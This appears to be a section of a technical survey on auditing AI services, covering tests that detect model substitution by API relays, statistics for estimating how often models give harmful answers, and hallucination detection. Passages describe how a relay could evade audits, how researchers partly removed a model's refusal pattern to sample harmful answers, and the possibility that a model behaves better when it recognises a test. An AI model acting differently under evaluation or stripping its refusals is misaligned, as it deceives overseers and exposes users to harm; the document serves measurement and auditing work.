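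The test needs only the text an API returns, but the auditor must have the claimed model's weights, so the test can't be used on an API said to serve Claude, Gemini or GPT-6.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the answers they tend to repeat differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these differences to test which model is answering, without needing its weights or long answers. Asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 tended to answer 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

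Bruckner used ten tasks, including picking a random number, naming a favourite colour, naming a city and flipping a coin. Each was posed in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving 40 probe cells, one for each task in each language. In July 2026, Bruckner sent each cell to 165 models through the relay OpenRouter, 30 times for most models and 15 times for expensive ones, at a temperature of 1. Together with a few extra queries at temperature zero, this produced 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

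A model's fingerprint is its set of answer frequencies in all 40 cells. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence in each cell and averaged over the cells. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(*x*) log₂(P(*x*)/M(*x*)) + ½ Σ Q(*x*) log₂(Q(*x*)/M(*x*))

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no answer in common. In the coin example, one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and the other 50%, so the average distribution M is 70% heads and 30% tails. The first sum is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168, and the second is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126. Adding half of each gives a divergence of about 0.147 bits.

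When Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves, the median distance between them was 0.140, compared with 0.463 between halves from different models. A threshold between these figures separates most genuine endpoints from impostors. Tightening it lets fewer impostors through but rejects more genuine endpoints. The equal error rate, where the two kinds of error are equally frequent, was 7.3% with all 40 cells, 10.6% with eight (about 120 one-word answers), and 23.3% with one.

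An error rate of 7.3% is good enough for deciding which endpoints to investigate, but not for accusing anyone. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 serve a model other than the one advertised. The test would flag about 46 of those 50 and about 69 of the other 950, so most of the flags would be false.

The figure also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because both halves of each genuine fingerprint came from the same mix of servers over the same period. When Bruckner compared deployments of the same model by different providers, the median distance rose to 0.227. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the two deployments were further apart than some pairs of different models. The distance between GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service and on Microsoft's Azure was 0.392, which is closer to the typical distance between two different models than to the typical distance between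 two samples of the same model. Some of these providers may have been serving an altered model, but the answers alone are not enough to tell that apart from an ordinary difference in software.

### Auditing a relay

In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published an audit that also uses simple choices but produces a p-value for each endpoint. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, which makes 250 requests. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the trusted reference. The five p-values *p_j* then go into one statistic:

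T = (1/5) Σ_*j* tan(π(½ − *p_j*))

The combined p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. With this formula, one informative question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one question gives *p* = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways to substitute one of 16 models for another, running 1,000 audits of each. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, but the average p-value was still about 0.005. For the four claimed models in their cost analysis, audits reached the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents each. Collecting the reference answers cost up to 96 cents more, but an auditor can reuse them.

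Another test kept the right model behind the endpoint and changed only its configuration. With DeepSeek Flash, a system prompt requesting answers in lowercase or in JSON, a common data format, led to a false rejection in at least 99% of audits. With GPT-6 Sol, larger changes, such as a neutral persona, led to a false rejection in every audit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, but some minor changes still produced false rejections in up to 31% of audits. The p-value was valid in all these cases because the answers really had changed, but that did not show whether the model had changed, which is what the customer wanted to know.

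Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem with knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (*KBF*), which asks about obscure facts because a new system prompt is less likely to change a model's answers to these than its random choices. Almost every model gives the correct boiling point of water, and hardly any gives a consistent answer about a sufficiently obscure compound. Between these extremes are questions that one model answers the same way each time and other models answer differently. For GPT-5.4, one such question is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which its stored answer is 126 °C. The answer need not be correct, since a consistent mistake identifies a model just as well.

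The auditor first has the reference model propose such facts and keeps those to which it gives stable answers. If a cheap model gives the same answer, the auditor can discard the question. The auditor then asks the reference model every remaining question again and counts how often the new answers contradict the stored ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on three of 224 questions (1.3%). Another run might produce more mismatches, so the auditor uses a 99% upper confidence bound on the rate, here about 4.4%. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the suspect and calculates how likely an endpoint with a 4.4% mismatch rate would be to produce at least as many mismatches. The auditor flags the suspect if this probability is below 5%, which requires at least 16 mismatches in 224 valid answers.

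Fang and colleagues tested 155 substitutions in which the claimed model was replaced by one that was cheaper or in the same price tier, and they detected all of them. They had no false alarms in 16 honest retests, or in 28 more with new questions in September 2026. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, one of the most expensive models they tested, cost about 67 cents. On six commercial relays, they flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude. Several relays sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the cheaper version deviated more often. This pattern fits a financial motive, but a mismatch does not show what the relay did.

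### How much variation to forgive

Even a provider that runs the right weights with the right settings will not reproduce the reference output exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps, which can vary with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment with a large Qwen model set to always output the most likely token, which should give the same answer every time. A thousand runs on the same input gave 80 different answers.

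Honest providers also differ in temperature, system prompts and repetition penalties. To test how this affects several methods, Fang and colleagues gave five models various roles, temperatures and retrieved documents, then ran 30 audits of honest endpoints and 60 of substitutes. KBF made no errors. The MMD test caught every substitute but flagged 29 of the 30 honest endpoints. It had flagged only one of 16 in their simpler retests, where the settings stayed the same.

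A higher threshold would prevent the false alarms but might also let real substitutions go undetected. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *API-TAIL* by setting the thresholds of the MMD and rank tests high enough to cover a wide range of honest configurations. Neither test ever detected the substitution when 10% of 200 requests went to the most closely examined substitute for each claimed model.

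Their own method relies on a difference between changed settings and occasional substitution. A new setting tends to make all of an endpoint's answers slightly more or less surprising, while substitution adds a few answers that are very surprising. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's weights to compute

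*z* = Σ_*t* (*s_t* − *H_t*) / √(Σ_*t* σ_*t*²)

where *s_t* is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, and *H_t* and σ_*t*² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model would produce there. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the values of *z* average about zero, which removes most of the shift that the answers share. The test then counts the answers with *z* above 3. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates between 16 and 19 honest configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in only 5% of audits, and takes the highest.

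Mei and colleagues' test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its own developer, which it almost never detected in long answers. The false-alarm rate depended on which configurations the researchers had thought to include. Without those that used penalties, the test falsely flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers.

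| Test | Reference needed | Answers per audit | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gao and colleagues | Weights or trusted endpoint | 250 | False alarms when settings change |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 100 | 8-bit quantisation |
| One-word answers, Bruckner | Trusted endpoint | 120 to 600 | Differences between honest providers |
| Relay audit, Miao and colleagues | Trusted endpoint | 250 | False alarms when prompts change |
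| KBF, Fang and colleagues | Trusted endpoint | 105 to 681 short facts | Quantised copies |
| API-TAIL, Mei and colleagues | Weights | 200 | Previous release of the same model |

An auditor has to decide which changes matter before choosing a test. KBF flagged none of nine quantised versions of two models. This suits a customer who only wants to know whether the relay has swapped the model, but not one who paid for full precision. API-TAIL is designed to accept quantised weights, because its simulated honest configurations include them.

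None of these methods can guarantee a low rate of false accusations against honest providers in general. Bruckner's error rate is an average over many comparisons and, as Miao and colleagues object, it gives no p-value for an individual audit. Their own p-value is valid only for endpoints whose answers have the same distribution as the reference's. API-TAIL's 5% limit applies to the simulated configurations, and at least one real endpoint exceeded it. KBF treats each question as an independent trial, although it sends ten in one request and a single cause may affect all ten answers. It raised no false alarms in 44 honest retests, which is encouraging, but even a true false-alarm rate of 6.6% would produce that result one time in twenty.

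An audit can be much more exact if the provider cooperates. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws. Over 98% of their tokens then match, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. The auditor still needs the model's weights. Without a shared seed, the same check works if customers can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw.

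### Evasion, hidden reasoning and missing references

A dishonest relay that recognises an audit can forward the audit's requests to the genuine model and keep cheating everyone else. Fifty requests for a random letter are easy to spot. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, but has not tested whether the fingerprints survive rewording. If they do not, the auditor will need new reference answers for each version. The rank test uses ordinary prompts and never repeats one, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider who knew the method. KBF lets an auditor generate private questions, and it still worked when Fang and colleagues rewrote them as ordinary queries and sent them one at a time. They do not claim that it works against a relay that recognises every probe.

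A relay can also substitute another model on a random fraction of requests. In simulations based on stored answers, Fang and colleagues detected this with 95% power after one round of questions if the fraction was above a threshold, which ranged from 22% to 75% depending on the models. A second round lowered that range to between 15% and 55%. Miao and colleagues estimated the fraction itself, also in simulation, and were typically off by about six percentage points when half the requests went to a substitute. Both results assume that the relay treats audit requests like any others.

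Hidden reasoning is a particular problem for one-word fingerprints. Bruckner's method requires the model to answer immediately, so the study excluded models that always reason first. It also excluded endpoints that supposedly answered directly but billed 40 to 60 tokens per one-word reply. The same rule would now exclude GPT-6 Astra, because customers cannot turn off its reasoning. An auditor could instead fingerprint the answers given after reasoning, but the reference and the suspect would need the same reasoning settings, and a relay may not apply the requested settings. KBF compares only final answers to factual questions, and Fang and colleagues have built question sets for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

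All these tests compare a suspect API with a reference the auditor already trusts. For Claude or GPT-6, that reference is the developer's own API, so outsiders can check a relay but not the developer's API itself. If a developer announced one model but served a compressed version from the first day, any relay that forwarded requests to its API would still match, and only evidence from inside the company could reveal the substitution.

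### Whether a model has changed since an earlier date

An outsider can, however, check whether a developer's API still behaves as it used to. The procedure is the same, except that the reference is a set of answers collected from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The auditor must collect them before the developer replaces the model, because nobody can sample a closed model afterwards.

From March to May 2026, Fang and colleagues repeatedly put the original questions to 16 models. All 16 passed for the first seven weeks. By the ninth week, the mismatch rate of a large Qwen model had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers found the same shift on the developer's official API. One small Llama model also narrowly failed. In September, on day 179, they retested 11 endpoints, and ten still matched their first answers. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to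 16.5%.

A change in an API's answers could come from new weights, a new system prompt or a different server. An auditor who compares a relay's answers with six-month-old answers from the official API may therefore blame the relay for a change that the developer made. It is safer to test both on the same day.

Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests an unchanged endpoint every week with a 5% false-positive rate, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces this chance to about 5%, but the auditor then needs more answers each week to detect a change of the same size.

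## Estimating how often a model misbehaves

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, an analyst needs to define the behaviour, such as recommending an unsafe dose of a medicine. The analyst also needs a source of random queries, called a query distribution, such as the questions customers send to a pharmacy's chatbot. A judge must then decide whether each answer shows the behaviour.

Every query *x* has an elicitation probability p(*x*), the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour. The model's misbehaviour rate is the average of these probabilities over the query distribution:

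*p* = E[p(*x*)]

If the analyst draws queries independently and samples one answer to each, the share of bad answers is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate *p*. Multiplying *p* by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, so a rate of 0.02% means about 1,000 failures in five million uses.

That forecast depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds every failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish, so the failure rate can only stay the same or rise as the definition broadens.

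The estimated rate also depends on whether one counts prompts or answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases (1.2% of prompts) in which the model's response was more harmful than a refusal. Users receive individual answers, but the published figures do not show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

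### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge flags a share *s* of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. The share of all answers that it flags is then

flagged = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

and the analyst can recover the true rate by rearranging:

*p* = (flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers. The analyst estimates *s* and *f* from a smaller set of answers that people have also labelled, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

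The correction works poorly for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of answers, and a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the judge will flag about 109 of 10,000 answers, of which only nine are bad. If the analyst estimated *f* from 1,000 good answers, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the model's rate of misbehaviour. It is better to have people read the 109 flagged answers and remove the false alarms. The analyst can then divide the number of confirmed bad answers by *s* to allow for those the judge missed.

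A regulator may only need to know whether the rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The judge would then flag 6.4% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged answers and 1,000 human-labelled ones, of which 50 are bad, the test passes the model only if the judge flags fewer than about 5.5% of the judged answers. Most of the gap between 5.5% and 6.4% comes from uncertainty about how often the judge wrongly flags good answers.

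Because the correction divides by *s* − *f*, a weak judge magnifies every other error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this difference for Mistral Large grading answers to biology questions and found 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison that applied a single set of judge error rates to two models, the corrected result favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. Lee and colleagues prove that analysts can reuse error rates if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's measurements suggest that analysts should check that this condition holds for each model before relying on it.

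### What a clean run shows

Now suppose the judge is perfect and finds nothing wrong in *n* answers to independently drawn queries. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean answers, the limit is about 0.1%, so the model could still misbehave about 1,000 times in a million uses.

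The chance that a model's true rate of misbehaviour is below a 95% limit depends partly on what the analyst had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

Some published limits are slightly higher because they come from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% for error at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval, which gives a limit of 0.12% after 3,000 clean answers. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the one-sided limit from 0.10% to 0.16%.

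A test run with no harmful answers is weaker evidence against a model being bad if a bad model would rarely give them. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other, after 520 harmless answers. That is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, the odds fall by less than 3%.

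These calculations assume that queries are independent, but queries in test sets rarely are. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of queries by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of queries per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 queries per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 queries provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%. Similarly, Kaur points out that a tester who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial.

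For agents that carry out long tasks, what evaluators can conclude from a clean run also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that failed ten times at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment if evaluators are to remain 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the same forty failures justify that confidence for only ten attempts.

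### How many queries it takes to see a rare behaviour

An analyst can use the same formula to plan a test. If a behaviour occurs in a share ε of answers, the probability that *n* independent queries all miss it is (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). To keep this below *h*, the analyst needs

*n* ≥ ln(1/*h*) / ε

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, it takes about 30,000 queries (ln(20) × 10,000) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. The costs below assume two cents per answer, the price of 500 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, and exclude input and hidden reasoning tokens.

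| Frequency of the behaviour | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | $60,000 |

Measuring how often a model misbehaves takes many more queries than seeing it misbehave once. The relative standard error of a count of failures is about one over the square root of the count, so an estimate with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 answers, that takes about a million queries.

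### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A single answer rarely shows how likely a query is to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this likelihood, called the elicitation probability, for each query in a small test set. It then uses the highest values to forecast how high the probabilities will reach in a much larger set.

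They want to estimate Q(*n*), the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. This serves as a forecast for the most dangerous of *n* queries. They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p(*x*))

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, a probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one half becomes 0.37.

The reason for taking the logarithm twice comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold shrinks roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. If the scores behave this way, the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line. The forecast then takes four steps:

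1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of *m* test queries and convert them into scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores. The share of queries that score at least as high as the *i*-th highest is about *i*/*m*.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares against the scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

Because the line is straight, −ln Q(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative logarithm then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another drop of a third gives 6.1 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of about 0.2%, and one more gives 4.1 for 100,000 queries, or about 1.7%. The analyst would therefore expect a set of 100,000 queries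 to contain a query that produces the failure about once in 60 tries, even though a single answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would very probably have shown no failure.

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries it is based on. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to about 0.27%. The line can also miss a separate group of dangerous queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 would contain no such query about 90% of the time. In that case, the analyst would still forecast 1.7% for 100,000 queries, even though about ten of them would probably use the trick.

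Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability, for older Claude models, among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

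Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method produced them in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Even a perfect value of Q(*n*) would be too low about 63% of the time, because at least one of *n* random queries exceeds it that often. The method's forecasts therefore tended to be cautious.

A deployment can also be risky when each query alone carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

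Most of these experiments used log-probabilities, rather than sampled answers, to calculate the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or a keyword within it. This takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores every other phrasing of the same information, and the keyword version assumes that an attacker can prefill the answer. Another experiment used the probability of the chosen letter in multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude models given various system prompts would choose power-seeking or similar options.

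Only one smaller experiment used plain repeated sampling. It drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword anywhere in each one. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When that probability rose from below one half in the test set to above one half in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

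Those results are encouraging, but they concern fairly high probabilities. If a query's elicitation probability is below 1%, an analyst who samples 100 answers will usually see no failures, and a measured probability of zero has no usable score. Without log-probabilities, the analyst in the worked example would need millions of answers to a single query to measure a probability of one in a million. The analyst can use fewer samples by stopping early on queries that look safe, because the fit uses only the ten highest scores.

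### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure very small elicitation probabilities with less computation. They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

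Judge errors probably inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in 63% of runs of 10,000 good answers.

Their cheaper method is importance sampling. The analyst makes an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, samples answers from the copy, and gives each answer a weight to correct for the alteration. If P is the original model, U the unsafe copy, and *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers to a query *x* is

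(1/*k*) Σ_*i* *h*(*y_i*) × P(*y_i* | *x*) / U(*y_i* | *x*)

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 answers and the copy gives those harmful answers half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of the copy's 500 answers will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, which is 0.0001. With 500 answers from the original model, the analyst would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

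To make the copy, they found a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusing and partly removed it. A copy that differs too much from the original gives unreliable estimates, because a few answers with very large weights can dominate the sum. To keep the two close, they mixed the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switched to the original after the first few tokens, and chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

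This method needs the model's weights, so a customer cannot use it on Claude or GPT-6, although the developer could. Angell and colleagues suggest that a later version might need only prefill and token probabilities, but providers have been withdrawing access to those too. Angell and colleagues tested the method only in single exchanges, with models that answer without reasoning first.

Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates of this kind come with no guarantee, and they offer a lower limit that does not depend on chance. A query's elicitation probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its harmful answers, so it must be at least the sum for the harmful answers already found. Nazeri and colleagues search for such answers by steering the model's activations, which requires the weights, but computing the sum requires only the probability of each answer. A poor search therefore makes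 the limit less informative but not false, provided the judge correctly identifies harmful answers. The limit can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed harmful answers.

### Choosing queries to reduce uncertainty

An analyst with only API access can also save queries by choosing each batch based on the answers so far. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (January 2026) applied this idea to fairness in *Audit Me If You Can*, with a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditing).

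BAFA estimates how much better a model performs for one group of people than for another. For a hate-speech filter, performance means the probability that the filter gives a higher score to a random hateful comment than to a random harmless one. The auditor calculates this separately for comments about each group and takes the difference. The procedure is as follows:

1. Send the model a small, balanced set of labelled examples and record its scores.
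2. Train two small language models to reproduce those scores within a set tolerance. Train one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Treat the two resulting gaps as the ends of an interval that should contain the true gap.
4. Send the examples on which the two small models disagree most, add the new scores, and repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

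In the first test, Hartmann and colleagues audited a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased. BAFA took 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups and labels took 5,956. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the auditors compared its performance for men and women. BAFA took 340 queries and balanced sampling took 1,748.

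The second result, which is closer to a real audit, is less impressive. The true gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. BAFA was also less accurate than random sampling for roughly the first hundred queries.

BAFA requires labelled examples, the group each one concerns, a numerical score from the audited model, and enough computing power to retrain the two small models in every round. Its interval is less reliable than a confidence limit. It covers only the gaps that the small models can represent, and it contained the true value less often in the GPT-4.1-mini test than in the first test. An auditor cannot apply the 3/*n* rule to queries that BAFA chooses, because they are not random draws.

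### When deployment queries differ from test queries

All these estimates apply only to the kinds of queries that the analyst sampled. Suppose 3,000 test queries produce no failures, but 1% of real users ask in a language that the test left out, and the model misbehaves in half of its answers to them. The deployment rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit calculated from the test. More test queries from the same source would lower the calculated limit without changing the deployment rate. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking test queries to real ones, a test with no failures places no limit on the deployment rate.

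Test prompts can differ greatly from what users actually send. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This comparison covers ordinary users, however, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

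The formula for planning a test fails in the same way if the test source never produces the relevant kind of query. An analyst could then send 30,000 queries to find a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 real uses and have no chance of seeing it.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. Attackers who learn which requests work will send more of them, so the most dangerous queries may become common much sooner than the straight line predicts.

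An estimate for a single query is fragile because it applies only to that query's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. The researchers then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewritten requests at random, so both parts had the same distribution and probably contained rewrites of many of the same original requests. The test therefore shows little about how well the method predicts risks for requests on new subjects.

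BAFA's interval applies only to the examples the auditor collected at one point in time, and a filter that treats two groups equally in old newspaper comments may treat them unequally in this year's slang. Estimates for agents rely on a similar assumption, that an agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the evaluators' prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the audit does not test this assumption. The correction for judge errors can also fail, because a judge may make different mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of answer.

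Developers can make test queries more representative by drawing them from their own usage records or from a limited release. Outsiders rarely have such records, but they can divide possible uses into categories and test each one. If 3,000 random queries in every category produce no failures, the 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate holds however common each category is in real use. The analyst still has to assume that the test queries represent their categories, that real queries contain no trigger absent from the test, and that the model does not behave better because it recognises a test.

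## Judging whether an answer can be relied on

A misbehaviour rate describes a model over many queries, but someone who has just received an answer wants to know whether to rely on that particular answer. It may be false because the model has no settled answer and in effect picked one at random, or because the prompt or training leads the model to assert something it would otherwise deny. Asking again can expose the first problem but not the second, since a model instructed to lie can repeat the same lie every time.

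### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call arbitrary errors of the first kind confabulations. Asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical. Their method measures how much the meaning of the answer varies:

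1. Ask the same question ten times.
2. Have a language model judge, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other. If the implication holds both ways, put the two answers in the same group.
3. Compute the share *p_k* of the answers in each group, and from these shares the entropy:

H = −Σ_*k* *p_k* ln *p_k*

Suppose seven of ten answers give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, two give 1930 and one gives 1936. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, about 2.30, if they all differed.

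Grouping answers by meaning stops "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as disagreement, but it can be too strict. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers, because a year does not imply a particular day, and wrongly reported a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on older models, such as Llama 2, using five sets of questions. They measured its performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The main version of the method uses token probabilities, but the version described above needs only text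 and performed about as well.

The method requires ten answers instead of one, plus the comparisons between them. If software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, it makes 18 implication checks when all ten answers agree and 90 when they all differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a Bayesian estimator to reduce this computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the entropy from a model's activations, which an API customer cannot access.

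Long answers take more computation to check because a paragraph contains many claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A biography with seven claims and two questions per claim would need 42 extra answers.

False claims in long answers also tend to come in runs, and semantic entropy is worse at detecting the later ones. In four small Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. A model that has just invented a birthplace in Vienna may then name a Viennese school with little variation between samples, because the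 school fits the text so far.

### Stated confidence and self-consistency

A check that takes less compute is to have the model state its confidence, from 0 to 100, along with its answer. Another check is self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, which is 0.7 in the bridge example. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using 17 tasks and three open models that reason before answering. They also averaged the two scores, so if seven of ten answers agree and those seven have a mean stated confidence of 90%, the combined score is 0.80.

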